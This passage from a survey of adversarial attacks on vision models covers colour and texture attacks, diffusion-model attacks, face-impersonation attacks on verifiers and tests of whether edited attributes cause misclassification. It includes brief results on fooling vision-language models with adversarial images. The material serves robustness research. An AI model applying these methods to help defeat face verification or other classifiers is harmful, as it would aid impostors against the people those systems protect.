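If the network gives a road pixel a 90% chance of being grey and a 10% chance of being brown, the entropy is about 0.33. For an umbrella with four equally likely colours, it is about 1.39. The hints therefore hold the road close to grey and leave the umbrella free to change. With as many as 500 hints, the search often produced unrealistic colours because it had to satisfy both the hints and the attack.

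Bhattad and colleagues tested the attack on photographs from ten ImageNet classes. With full access to the classifier, it produced the chosen wrong class in 99.78% of attempts against ResNet-50, 99.83% against DenseNet-121 and 100% against VGG-19. The hue and saturation attack of Hosseini and Poovendran, which can vary only two numbers, succeeded in 1.20% of targeted attempts on ImageNet. Both attacks change only colour, so the difference in success resembles the one between α and β in SemanticAdv.

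### Borrowing a texture

The second attack, tAdv, adds texture from another picture. To make a classifier label a lighthouse beacon as a nautilus, it takes texture from a photograph of a nautilus. The program picks the photograph of the target class that is closest to the original in a network's feature space, because the original then needs less alteration. Texture from randomly chosen pictures also fools the classifier, but it leaves more visible artefacts.

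The program describes texture with Gram matrices, calculated from the feature maps of a VGG-19 network. Each entry measures how strongly two patterns i and j occur in the same places:

Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ fᵢ,ₚ · fⱼ,ₚ, summed over all positions p

Suppose a "dots" channel has the values 1, 0, 1, 0 at four positions and a "lines" channel has 1, 0, 0, 1. Their entry in the Gram matrix is the sum of the products at each position, which is 1 because both channels are active only at the first. Shuffling the positions of both channels in the same way doesn't change this sum, so a Gram matrix captures texture and ignores layout. In tAdv the two channels come from neighbouring layers of the network, which Bhattad and colleagues found gave more natural pictures than using a single layer.

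The loss is a weighted sum:

L = u · L_texture + v · (−log F(I)_t)

L_texture measures the difference between the Gram matrices of the altered picture I and the texture source. The usual weights are u = 250 and v = 0.001. The program changes the pixels of I directly, without an editor or colouring network. Nothing strictly limits the size of the change or confines it to texture, so the program relies on stopping early, usually after 14 steps, because longer runs can make the photograph look like a painting.

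With these weights, tAdv made ResNet-50 predict the target class on 97.99% of attempts, DenseNet-121 on 99.72% and VGG-19 on 99.50%. Bhattad and colleagues also set v to zero, which left the classifier out of the search. The success rate against ResNet-50 was then 25.00% with u = 250 but 99.61% with u = 500, so texture from a similar photograph of the target class was enough to fool the classifier.

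Both attacks make much larger changes than Carlini and Wagner's pixel attack. The largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.448 for cAdv and 0.198 for tAdv, compared with 0.054 for the pixel attack. Participants in the paper's user study still often mistook the altered images for the real photographs, though Fazlija and colleagues later found that people rated cAdv's images as less real than unaltered ones.

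The attacks also work on image-captioning models. The loss is then the sum of the errors over the words of the attacker's target caption, and the attacker can try to replace a single word and keep the others. In one example, recolouring a picture changed "stop sign" in its caption to "cat sitting".

These attacks transferred to other models better than pixel attacks did, but far from reliably. Of the cAdv images made on ResNet-50, 28.56% fooled DenseNet-121 and 31.00% fooled VGG-19. The figures were 24.51% and 34.84% for tAdv, and 16.50% and 11.00% for Carlini and Wagner's pixel attack. In *TRAIL*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025) judge that colour and texture attacks of this kind work very well with full access to the model but poorly without it. They argue that the search exploits features of the attacked model that other models may not share. They use a diffusion model to look for features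 that more models have in common.

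## Attacks with text prompts and diffusion models

The editors and colouring networks in the attacks above produce a picture in one pass, whereas a diffusion model takes many steps, and an attacker can interfere at any of them. A text prompt also influences every step, so an attacker could use it to specify an attribute in plain words. Few published attacks do this, and most are designed only to keep the picture looking natural while making the classifier mislabel it.

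### One denoising step

Many of these attacks use a denoising rule called DDIM (short for denoising diffusion implicit models). Write x_t for the noisy code at step t. The process starts at x_T, which is mostly noise, and ends at the finished picture x₀. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the code. Call this estimate ε, and let ᾱ_t be a number that rises from near 0 to 1 as the noise disappears. DDIM first forecasts the finished picture:

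x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε) / √ᾱ_t

It then mixes a smaller amount of the same noise back in:

x_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} · x̂₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) · ε

Suppose ᾱ rises from 0.36 to 0.64, one value in the code is 0.7, and the network estimates its noise as 0.2. The forecast is (0.7 − 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.9, and the new value is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.84.

The prompt works through ε. The network estimates the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and the program exaggerates the difference by a factor w:

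ε = ε_without + w · (ε_with − ε_without)

DDIM adds no fresh randomness, so the same starting code and prompt always give the same picture. Running DDIM backwards from a photograph gives a starting code that nearly reproduces it. But Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* that adding a little noise to this code can make the result look quite different from the photograph.

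### Changing the starting code

The most direct attack treats the whole chain of steps as one function and searches for a starting code whose finished picture fools the classifier f:

maximise L(f(x₀(x_T))) over x_T

Here L is a loss that grows as the classifier moves away from the correct label. Every change to the starting code goes through the full denoising process, which tends to turn it into believable image content, but the gradient must pass back through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory. Hu and colleagues add that the search may exploit weaknesses in the diffusion model instead of the classifier, so the image may no longer match its prompt.

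An early example comes from Wang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks via Diffusion Models*. Their search minimises

λ · LPIPS(x, x′) − KL(f(x), f(x′))

LPIPS measures the visual difference between two images using a neural network's features, and KL measures how far apart the classifier's two lists of scores are. The search can adjust the starting code, the diffusion model's parameters, or both.

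The attack altered 500 portraits so that a classifier trained to recognise 307 celebrities would mistake each person for anyone else. With full access to the classifier, it succeeded on 99.2% to 100% of the portraits. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), used to judge image quality, compares the statistics of two image collections and is lower when they are more alike. The altered portraits scored between 36.6 and 37.9, close to the 30.7 of unaltered ones.

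In the black-box version, the gradients came from a network trained on ImageNet instead of the face classifier. Two of the three variants still succeeded on every portrait, but the FID of their images rose to about 95. The program checked the face classifier's output and kept searching until the label changed, so these aren't ordinary transfer results. The program could simply distort a portrait until the classifier failed, and Wang and colleagues describe many of the results as unrealistic. Saving the images from one of these variants as JPEG files restored the correct label for 32.8% of them.

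A faster variant skips the gradient search and copies part of another person's starting code into the portrait:

x_T = (1 − m) · x_T(source) + m · x_T(other person)

The mask m marks the areas that influence the classifier most, typically the eyes, nose and chin. The attack's success rate was 98.8% to 99.8%. But if a portrait is given someone else's eyes and nose, people may also see a different person, and the classifier's new answer may be right.

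For comparison, Wang and colleagues used the attribute editor AttGAN to run an attack that could change only age. It succeeded on 71.8% of the portraits, with an FID of 48.9. The two attacks use different generators, so the gap between their results doesn't measure the effect of restricting an attack to one attribute.

### Nudging every step

An attacker can avoid the long gradient by nudging each intermediate code towards the wrong class. AdvDiff works this way, and so does the attack of Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, which proceeds as follows:

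1. The diffusion model takes an ordinary denoising step guided by the true class, which gives x̄_{t−1}.
2. The program adds a nudge towards the target class y_tar: x̃_{t−1} = x̄_{t−1} + σ_t² · s · ∇ log p(y_tar | x̄_{t−1}).
3. If the attacker supplies a reference photograph, the program blends in a noisy copy of it in the areas that matter most to the classifier.
4. Once the picture is complete, the program adds noise to it again, nudges the noisy code towards the target class and restarts from there. It makes three such rounds.

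In the second step, p is the classifier's score for the target class, σ_t² is the variance of the noise at step t, and s sets the strength of the nudge. Unlike DDIM, this process adds fresh noise at every step. Huang and Tang use 1,000 steps.

Each adversarial adjustment during denoising needs only one gradient from the classifier, and later steps can smooth away its visible traces. But the classifier was trained on clean images and here receives noisy ones. For face recognition, Huang and Tang therefore give the model the predicted clean image x̂₀ instead.

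The attack was tested on 1,000 ImageNet images, each with a chosen wrong class as the target. The attacker had full access to ResNet-50 and none to the other nine classifiers.

| Attack | Success on ResNet-50 | Average on nine other classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 94.4% | 23.81% |
| cAdv | 92.5% | 32.27% |
| AdvDiff | 92.1% | 49.66% |
| *ScoreAdv* | 97.6% | 51.20% |

The transfer rates, even for plain projected gradient descent, are surprisingly high for attacks that must produce one particular label out of 1,000. The last column may therefore count any wrong label as a success.

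Nudging more of the steps raised the success rate but lowered image quality. *ScoreAdv* also withstood DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. DiffPure lowered the success rate of *ScoreAdv* by 18.7 percentage points, compared with 51.2 for projected gradient descent.

### Forecasting the finished picture

Hu and colleagues try to get a better gradient without tracing the whole chain. Their method, ResAdv-DDIM, repeats three operations:

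1. From the current code x_t, it takes k large DDIM steps straight to a rough finished picture, g(x_t), where k is between 1 and 4.
2. It adjusts x_t to raise the classifier's loss on that rough picture.
3. It takes one ordinary, small denoising step from the adjusted code.

As a formula, with M for the classifier:

x_{t−1} = DDIM(argmax L(M(g(x_t))))

With k = 1, the rough image is the prediction x̂₀. More steps give a sharper prediction but need more computation. To keep the image faithful to its prompt, the method also denoises an unperturbed copy and limits the ℓ2 distance between the two codes.

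The forecasts help a lot, especially for 3D objects. In this table, the images were tested on classifiers other than the one that guided the search, while the 3D objects were tested on the same model that guided it.

| Large steps (k) | Success, images | Time per image | Success, 3D objects | Time per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.3% | 4.5 s | 45.1% | 7.5 s |
| 1 | 54.7% | 6.9 s | 90.2% | 30.4 s |
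| 4 | 60.1% | 7.9 s | 92.2% | 40.1 s |

Hu and colleagues also weaken the prompt's influence near the edges of the picture, which leaves the attack more freedom in the background. This raised the success rate from 48.3% to 52.3% with a tight limit on the codes, but made no difference with a looser one.

### Broader labels and 3D objects

Hu and colleagues choose their broader labels, such as "boat" for a canoe, from WordNet. People first remove categories that are too general. The program then takes the most specific category on each remaining branch that still contains narrower ones. Finally, it removes any chosen category that lies inside another. A typical prompt is for a realistic image of a boat, "specifically, canoe".

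The score also uses the second, similar picture that the generator supplies:

(pairs where the attack succeeds and the similar picture is correct) / (pairs where the similar picture is correct)

If the classifier recognises 80 of 100 similar pictures, and the attack succeeds in 40 of those 80 cases, the success rate is 50%. The rate therefore leaves out attacks on objects that the classifier can't recognise anyway.

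The broader labels change the ranking of the attacks. The table shows average success over six classifiers. The search used ResNet-50 and DeCoWA, which transforms the images during the search to improve transfer. The attacks did not have to produce a particular wrong answer.

| Attack | Original ImageNet labels | Broader labels |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, a pixel attack | 58.8% | 63.7% |
| AdvDiff | 27.5% | 3.2% |
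| SD-NAE, which searches through the whole chain | 61.7% | 26.3% |
| VENOM, another text-driven diffusion attack | 31.4% | 28.1% |
| Hu and colleagues | 75.8% | 57.4% |

SD-NAE's success rate fell by more than half on the broader labels, so many of its errors were probably confusions between closely related classes. The pixel attack had the highest success rate on these labels, but it changed the images much more, with an LPIPS of 0.207 compared with 0.048 for Hu and colleagues' attack.

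AdvDiff's results also show why it is hard to compare numbers across papers. Hu and colleagues report a 4.9% success rate for AdvDiff when ResNet-50 alone guides the search, about a tenth of the transfer rate reported for it in *ScoreAdv*. The two teams used different diffusion models, test classifiers and scoring rules, and how they set up a competitor's attack may affect the results as much as the attack itself.

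For 3D objects, Hu and colleagues use Trellis, a diffusion model that produces objects instead of pictures. They render each object from random camera positions and search for a code that fools the classifier from many angles. They then test the classifier on a video of the rotating object. The attack's success rate was 92.2%, but this counts only the objects that the classifier recognised before the attack, which were 21.5% of the total. When Hu and colleagues rendered attacked objects in other software with different lighting and materials, accuracy rose from 7.7% to 20.0%, so the attack lost some of its effect.

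Another experiment used multiple-choice questions about vehicles, with a small CLIP model guiding the search. The images fooled the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B in 22.2% of cases with the forecasts and 11.1% without them. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rates were 35.1% and 16.2%.

Some of the resulting pictures do show a nameable change, such as fog around a castle or different lighting on a jellyfish. But no one specified these changes in advance. The search happened to find them, and another run might find different ones.

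### Fitting the model to a photograph first

An attack that starts from a photograph aims to fool a classifier and preserve the picture. These goals conflict, since the easiest way to fool a classifier is to damage the picture. Jiang and colleagues handle the goals one after the other and call this "preference alignment", a term for training a generative model to produce what its users want.

In the first stage, they train a small set of extra parameters, called a LoRA adapter, on the single photograph until the diffusion model reproduces it reliably even when the starting code is disturbed. The second stage attacks the starting code and the later steps together. It updates the starting code by

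z_T ← Π(z_T + μ · sign(m))

where m accumulates gradients from successive rounds, μ is the step size, and Π keeps each value within 0.4 of where it began. Like BoundStyle's limit, this is a norm budget on the code.

During denoising, the program also nudges the noise estimate. To avoid showing the classifier a poor early forecast, it blends the forecast with the original photograph's code:

√(1 − ᾱ_t) · original + (1 − √(1 − ᾱ_t)) · forecast

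At ᾱ_t = 0.36, the classifier receives a blend of 80% original and 20% forecast. The forecast's share grows as the forecast improves. The program also averages gradients over the intermediate forecasts so that the attack relies less on the quirks of one classifier.

Jiang and colleagues tested each component on 1,000 images, using ResNet-50 to guide the search and without targeting a particular output. The last column shows the average success rate on nine other classifiers, which mislabel about 7% of the images even without an attack.

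| What the attack changes | Nudges at each step | Averaging over forecasts | Gradient | Transfer success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting code | No | No | Approximate | 48.28% |
| Starting code | Yes | No | Approximate | 54.88% |
| Starting code | No | Yes | Approximate | 62.38% |
| Starting code | Yes | Yes | Approximate | 75.32% |
| Starting code | Yes | Yes | Exact | 88.02% |
| Prompt embedding | Yes | Yes | Exact | 62.08% |

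The approximate gradient skips the denoising steps and multiplies the gradient at the final image by a constant. The exact gradient is computed through the whole denoising chain, recalculating intermediate values to save memory. The exact gradient worked better even with 10 steps instead of 50, and longer chains made it weaker. In the same test, cAdv transferred in 32.04% of cases, and the hue and saturation attack of Hosseini and Poovendran in 36.38%.

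The attack in the last row changes the prompt embedding, the numbers into which a text encoder turns the prompt. Jiang and colleagues found that this preserved the picture better than changing the starting code (LPIPS of 0.09 against 0.23, CLIP similarity to the original of 0.91 against 0.83), but the attack transferred less often. Their measurements seem to conflict with *SCA* (2024), which argues against changing the embedding because it carries much of the information that keeps the picture's meaning intact.

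### Querying the classifier under attack

Transfer attacks depend on how closely the attacker's model resembles the real target. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, instead used the target's own scores. They estimate the gradient by trying q random directions u around a code x:

ĝ = (1/qη) · Σ [S(x + ηu_k) − S(x)] · u_k

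S is the logarithm of the target's score for the strongest wrong class, and η is the size of each trial move. A direction gets positive weight if it raises S and negative weight if it lowers S. The attacker doesn't choose the wrong class, which can change during the search.

The attack works on the last five of 20 denoising steps and on the code from which they start. It uses up to 120 queries for each of these six codes, or at most 720 per photograph. Across eleven classifiers, it lowered average accuracy from 89.4% to 12.1%, with an FID of 59.6, compared with 57.8 for unaltered images. The strongest transfer attack, the exact-gradient version by Jiang and colleagues, lowered accuracy to 17.7% with an FID of 72.0. The comparison is uneven because this attack needs a service that returns its scores and allows hundreds of near-identical requests, whereas a transfer attack needs no queries.

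Chen and colleagues also tried adding guidance from a prompt that names the strongest wrong class. This lowered accuracy further, to 6.1%, but raised the FID to 67.4. They acknowledge that the guidance can introduce features of the wrong class, which puts the original label in doubt.

The other version makes a small change to the prompt embedding and barely affects the FID. Neither version has much effect without the search over codes. ResNet-50 kept 85.2% accuracy under guidance from the wrong class and 67.9% under changes to the embedding. The search alone, at 60 queries per code, reduced accuracy to 20.8%.

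*Decision Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models* (2026) addresses attacks on services that return only a label. Chen and colleagues found an older method much weaker in this setting, where it left ResNet-50 with 45.2% accuracy after 7,200 queries. That method stops just past the point where the label changes, so rounding the pixels to whole numbers when saving the file moves many images back across that point.

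### Impersonation with a diffusion model

*DiffAttack* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026), which shares its name with an older diffusion attack on image classifiers, uses diffusion models to alter a portrait so that face verifiers match it to a chosen person. For each pair of faces, the attack adds noise to the code of the source portrait and trains a LoRA adapter for 45 steps to restore a portrait that matches the other person. Three verifiers guide the training, and a fourth tests the result.

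The loss has three parts. The first pulls the new face's embedding towards the target's until the verifier would accept the match. The second keeps the embedding moving in the direction from source to target. The third penalises any remaining similarity to the source.

| Verifier under attack | Success on FFHQ portraits | Success on CelebA-HQ portraits |
|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 87.72% | 89.50% |
| IRSE50 | 93.45% | 93.65% |
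| FaceNet | 62.63% | 62.63% |
| MobileFace | 94.24% | 95.03% |

The average was 84.86%, compared with 4.31% for unaltered portraits. The nominal false positive rate was 1%, ten times the rate Frontex recommends for border control. For MobileFace, the threshold was even looser in practice, because the verifier accepted 13.6% of unaltered CelebA-HQ pairs. Parlayıcı and colleagues found thresholds that were too loose in other face attacks as well.

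The loss rewards any change that makes the portrait look more like the target and less like its subject, so people might also mistake the new face for the target. Ahmadieh and Karimian report a signal-to-noise ratio of 24.54 decibels, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 15 brightness levels out of 255. That is large compared with pixel attacks, but it doesn't show whether the subject is still recognisable.

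### Attribute directions and edit instructions

The denoising network in many diffusion models is a U-Net, which compresses its input towards the middle and then expands it. The features in the middle block form a space called h-space. As in other latent spaces, moving these features in one direction can change a single attribute of the finished picture, such as the smile, and an edit can combine several directions in different amounts. The attack in *SemDiff* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) optimises attributes in this space.

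In an attack of this form, the attacker chooses only a few numbers, and each has a meaning that people can check. For instance, the attacker could report that a little more smile and a little more age caused the error. However, the attacker has less freedom than in a search over whole codes. Qiu and colleagues had almost no success against face verifiers when they varied only attribute values in StarGAN, although a search over several attributes at once can try more combinations. Directions in h-space can also be entangled, so adding a smile may cause other changes.

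*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) also attacks h-space, but it adds noise to photographs to disrupt these features instead of seeking such a direction. The noise is meant to protect the person shown, so that a diffusion model can't learn to generate new pictures of them. The attack targets the generator and involves no classifier.

Written instructions are another way to state the attribute. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Instruct2Attack*, give a diffusion model a photograph and an edit instruction, then search for a code that satisfies both and fools the classifier:

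maximise L(f(G(z, photograph, instruction))) over z

Here G is the diffusion model and z is the code. An instruction can describe changes for which nobody has labelled data or found a direction. But many different images can satisfy the same instruction. If the instruction is to add snow, the search picks a snowy version of the photograph that the classifier gets wrong. The error might come from the snow, from its exact pattern, or from some other detail that changed along with it.

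### Which attacks move towards a stated attribute

*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* sorts attacks by how they use the diffusion model, such as perturbing its codes or guiding it with a classifier. The table below sorts them by the visual attribute the attacker requests.

| Attack | What the attacker specifies | Does it move towards a stated attribute? |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | A photograph and an edit instruction | Yes |
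| Dai and colleagues | Attributes to adjust in h-space | Yes |
| Hu and colleagues | A text, usually naming an object | Only if the text names one |
| Wang and colleagues | A photograph, sometimes with a second one to copy from | No |
| *SCA* | A photograph | No |
| Huang and Tang | The true class, a wrong class and optionally a photograph | No |
| Jiang and colleagues | A photograph | No |
| Chen and colleagues | A photograph | No |
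| Ahmadieh and Karimian | A photograph and a person to impersonate | No |

Researchers use "semantic" in two nearly opposite senses, which obscures this difference. For Liu and colleagues, a semantic attack changes something meaningful in the picture, whereas in *SCA*, semantic consistency means that the picture's meaning stays the same. Wang and colleagues describe their attack as a change to attributes such as colour and context, but they use no attribute labels, and the search determines what changes.

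Most of these methods would need more than a new prompt, such as "a portrait with blonde hair", to become attribute-defined attacks. The loss of Wang and colleagues penalises every visible difference from the original, so it would penalise a new hair colour as well as artefacts. Jiang and colleagues train their model to reproduce the original photograph, including its black hair. An attribute-defined version would have to compare the result with a blonde edit of the same portrait made without any influence from the classifier.

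## Whether the named attribute causes the misclassification

A blonde edit made without the classifier's influence can also help explain why a model misreads the attacked portrait. The cause may be the blonde hair, a hidden pattern that the search added to the edit, or damage that the editor does to every picture it processes.

### The exact question

Write a for the value of the named attribute and r for everything else in the picture. The original portrait is (a, r), with black hair. The attacked portrait is (a′, r′), with blonde hair and small changes elsewhere. The model gets the original right and the attacked portrait wrong. Two pictures that the attacker never submits would show why:

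| | Everything else unchanged (r) | Everything else as in the attacked portrait (r′) |
|---|---|---|
| Black hair (a) | The original, which the model gets right | An error here means that the blonde hair is unnecessary |
| Blonde hair (a′) | An error here means that the blonde hair is enough | The attacked portrait, which the model gets wrong |

If the model classifies both of the extra pictures correctly, the error depends on the blonde hair and the other changes together. Researchers can only approximate these pictures, because no editor changes only the hair.

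### The argument that the attribute is a cover

In an attack such as SemanticAdv, the new hair colour may only give people a harmless reason why the picture looks different. The argument for this view has three premises:

1. An edited picture can carry a pattern that people do not notice.
2. The search keeps whatever fools the model, whether or not it has anything to do with the attribute.
3. The attribute alone does not fool the model.

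*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) gives evidence that a network can hide patterns in the images it produces. Chu and colleagues trained one network to turn aerial photographs into maps and another to turn the maps back into photographs, requiring the round trip to return the original. The second network restored black dots on a white roof from an area of the map that looked solid grey, because the first network had hidden the details there in faint, fine-grained variations. Adding noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, or saving the map as a JPEG file, ruined the reconstruction. Chu and colleagues could also add a faint signal to almost any map and make the second network produce an aerial photograph of their choice. StarGAN, the image editor used in SemanticAdv, is trained with a similar round-trip requirement.

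The second premise follows from SemanticAdv's loss, which measures the distance to the target face and the smoothness of the weights. Neither term favours errors that the hair colour causes, and the search can adjust hundreds of thousands of weights.

Qiu and colleagues ran the test that the third premise requires. On one of their verifiers, at the loosest threshold, three of 1,280 portraits matched the target after StarGAN had only reconstructed them. Four matched with 17 plain edits per portrait, and all 1,280 matched after the search. At the two stricter thresholds, no reconstruction or plain edit succeeded on any verifier. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the success "comes from adding adversarial perturbations through interpolation".

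An attribute alone can cause dodging more easily than impersonation, but hair colour seems to have little effect on dodging either. *CounterFace* (2024) tested face-recognition systems on synthetic faces with changed attributes. Hair colours, headbands and scarves caused few or no failures to match the same person, even for the older FaceNet model. A version of ArcFace, another recognition model, was the most sensitive to such changes.

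The evidence shows that blonde hair alone is not enough to fool these verifiers, but not that the hidden pattern would still work on black hair. Testing that would require restoring the original hair colour in a successful image without changing anything else. With full access to the verifier, a pixel attack on the unedited portrait also succeeds every time, so fooling the verifier does not require an edit. However, that attack produces a different pattern.

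The argument also doesn't apply to every attack. Bhattad and colleagues could produce the target class almost every time with borrowed texture alone, without using the classifier. The change of texture seems to cause the misclassification there, although matching the texture through another network's features could also introduce a pattern that people don't notice.

### Does the cause matter?

An attacker needs only a picture that people accept and the model misclassifies. Hosseini and Poovendran even count a misclassified, unaltered photograph as an adversarial example with zero perturbation. This reasoning holds for a service that accepts uploaded portraits, because an impostor gets in whether the error comes from blonde hair or a hidden pattern.

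The cause of the misclassification matters when someone acts on the explanation. An impostor standing in front of a camera can dye their hair, but can't wear a pattern that exists only in an image file. Adding more blonde people to the training data may not protect the classifier against that pattern.

Whether the named attribute causes the error also matters for claims about what a model has learned. Qiu and colleagues found that edits to colour worked better than edits to local shapes, and inferred that the verifiers were "more robustly trained in terms of detecting local shapes compared to colors". But almost none of the plain edits succeeded, whatever the attribute. The ranking therefore shows which edits are most useful to the search, not which attributes confuse a verifier.

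### Controls that separate the causes

The attacks by Qiu and colleagues and by Joshi and colleagues search for settings or features that fool the model. In the later *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024) search only over the words of a prompt, not the contents of an image. In *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) edit photographs without trying to fool a model. The table lists the controls in these four works.

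| Control | Possible causes of an error | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction without an edit | Damage by the editor | Qiu and colleagues, Yin and colleagues |
| Plain edit without a search | The attribute, its side effects or damage by the editor | Qiu and colleagues, Yin and colleagues |
| Random attribute values | The same, at settings that no search has chosen | Joshi and colleagues; Zhu and colleagues, with random words |
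| Edit followed by pixel noise | The edit, or noise unrelated to the attribute | Qiu and colleagues |
| Photographs that naturally have the attribute | The attribute or whatever usually accompanies it | Zhu and colleagues |

Subtracting the error rate on reconstructions from the error rate on plain edits removes the effect of the editor's general damage, but not the side effects of a particular edit. Shukla gives an example with a classifier that detects smiles. When the generator StyleGAN2 was used to make faces more feminine, it also exaggerated the smiles and darkened the lipstick. If the classifier then labels a face "smiling", the cause may be a real smile rather than the change in gender.

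Shukla avoids such edits by adding pixel noise that changes a gender classifier's output, then checking whether the smile classifier's answer changes too. People still see the same face. But the two classifiers share every layer except the last, so noise aimed at one can also disturb the other directly. A changed answer is therefore only weak evidence that the smile classifier relies on gender.

Testing random values helps when a search might have exploited a flaw in the editor. Joshi and colleagues found errors with random AttGAN settings, so those errors don't depend on an optimised pattern, though they could still come from damage the editor did to the images.

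In the edit-then-noise control, SemanticAdv's images transfer better than edited portraits with pixel noise added. This suggests that the hidden pattern in SemanticAdv's images differs from ordinary noise, but not that the hair colour causes the misclassification.

Natural photographs contain no damage from image editing and no hidden pattern, but the people in them differ in many ways at once. In one of the two training set-ups in *Measuring Hidden Bias within Face Recognition via Racial Phenotypes* (2021), verification accuracy was 97.0% for people with blonde hair and 89.9% for people with black hair. Hair colour varies with ancestry, and therefore with skin tone and how often similar faces appear in the training data, so the 7.1-point gap doesn't show how changing only a person's hair colour would affect accuracy.

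*A Comprehensive Study on Face Recognition Biases Beyond Demographics* (2021) adds control groups and reports the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. The rate was 5.11% for faces labelled "chubby" and 6.85% for the others. The two corresponding control groups had nearly equal rates, 6.38% and 6.49%, so sampling is unlikely to explain the gap. But chubby faces may also differ from the rest in age or sex, and these control groups can't rule that out.

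### Errors caused by words

Zhu and colleagues wanted to find conditions that people can describe in which classifiers fail. Their prompts follow a template with blanks for the number of animals, colour, appearance, gesture, background, weather and viewing angle. The weather, for example, can be sunny, rainy, cloudy, snowy, windy, foggy, stormy or humid. The animal itself stays fixed. A genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection, fills in the other words:

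1. It starts with 20 random prompts for an animal, and Midjourney, a commercial image generator, draws pictures from each.
2. It gives each prompt p the score F(p) = ASR(p) + 0.1 · SEM(p). ASR is the share of its pictures that the classifier gets wrong, and SEM is the CLIP similarity between the pictures and a text such as "a photo of a cat".
3. It picks pairs of parent prompts, favouring high scores. A child prompt takes each word from one parent or the other, and each word has a 1% chance of changing at random.
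4. It selects prompts for the next generation, again favouring high scores, and removes two words of the worst prompt from the vocabulary.
5. It stops after eight generations.

This procedure cannot adjust individual pixels. Midjourney also generates a new picture each time, so a prompt scores well only if the classifier mislabels several different pictures.

The tests covered ten animals, with 160 pictures of each per method. The target was a ResNet-101 classifier, first as trained on ImageNet and then after further training on a balanced set of animal photographs. The table gives the share of pictures the classifier got wrong.

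| Choice of words | Trained on ImageNet | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| The animal's name only | 4.1% | 1.0% |
| Random words | 36.5% | 29.3% |
| Combinatorial testing, which covers combinations of words systematically | 37.6% | 31.5% |
| Genetic search | 84.7% | 85.7% |

Without any search, random descriptions caused errors in about a third of the pictures, so much of the difficulty comes from unusual scenes. The search found especially difficult combinations.

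Zhu and colleagues examined 198 misclassified pictures from the most successful prompts to identify the words responsible. "Foggy" appeared in the prompts for 46.3% of the pictures and "humid" in those for 35.5%, compared with 12.5% each if all eight weather words were equally common. "Stretching" appeared in 53.3% and "green" in 61.0%.

These frequencies don't prove that each word causes errors. In a genetic algorithm, a harmless word can spread because it happens to share a prompt with a harmful one. "Humid" may well be such a word, since humidity is invisible and Midjourney has to draw something else, such as haze. Testing the words in new prompts gives better evidence. Twelve prompts that combined frequent words, such as a dog wearing clothes on a foggy day, gave 48 new pictures, and the classifier misclassified 72.9% of them, compared with 29.3% for random words. Because the prompts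 combined several words, this test doesn't show how much each one contributed.

The most useful control uses real photographs. Zhu and colleagues searched Google for descriptions such as a stretching cat or a horse in fog and collected 50 photographs. The classifier got 42% of them wrong, compared with 14% of 50 photographs found by searching for random words. The samples are small, so the 95% confidence interval for this difference of 28 percentage points is wide, roughly 11 to 45. Because the photographs are real, a hidden pattern introduced by Midjourney can't explain the result. Another difference that comes with the attribute still could, since a horse in fog may also be farther from the camera.

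Testing the same prompts on other generators provides a similar check. Zhu and colleagues optimised prompts with Midjourney, then gave them to six other image models. The success rate was 93% with Midjourney, 63% with DALL·E 3, 73% with Stable Diffusion and 78% to 90% with the other four. The models shared only the prompts and each generated its own pixels, so a quirk of Midjourney can explain at most part of the effect.

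The finished pictures also transferred between classifiers. Eleven other classifiers, including two with adversarial training, each misclassified 86% to 92% of the pictures made against a ResNet. The same scenes seem to be difficult for different networks.

The common words also caused errors in a classifier that sorts people by race, which got 53.3% of 120 generated pictures wrong, compared with 25.0% for random words. This result is weaker because the correct answer came from the prompt, and Midjourney may not have drawn a person whom people would place in the requested category.

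A search over words can also produce misclassifications by removing the animal from the picture, so the score includes CLIP similarity. Ten volunteers rated how clearly the pictures showed the intended animal, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 8.1 with the similarity term and 3.3 without it. Without that term, many of the classifier's apparent errors might have been correct descriptions of pictures with no recognisable animal.

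### Editing attributes without an attack

Yin and colleagues measure how much ordinary changes of attribute affect segmentation models, which label every pixel of a picture. For appearance, a vision-language model first describes a photograph, and a language model changes one property in the description, such as "white horse" to "blue horse". A diffusion model then makes the edit. When the edit concerns one object, the program restores the rest of the picture at every denoising step:

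z* ← M ⊙ z* + (1 − M) ⊙ z

Here z* is the code of the edited picture, z is the code of the original at the same step, and M marks the object. The object keeps its outline, so the original pixel labels remain usable. To change the object's geometry, the program shrinks or moves it, adjusts the labels to match, and fills the gap with background.

The score is the mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, the intersection over union is the number of pixels in both the predicted and the correct region, divided by the number in at least one of them. The mIoU is the average over all classes. The table gives the average mIoU for 13 models on edited versions of two photograph collections, Pascal VOC and COCO.

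| Pictures | Pascal VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 84.4% | 44.6% |
| Reconstructed without an edit | 83.2% | 43.9% |
| New object colour | 80.5% | 41.9% |
| New object material | 60.0% | 39.2% |
| New weather | 79.6% | 37.5% |
| New style, such as a painting | 76.2% | 35.6% |

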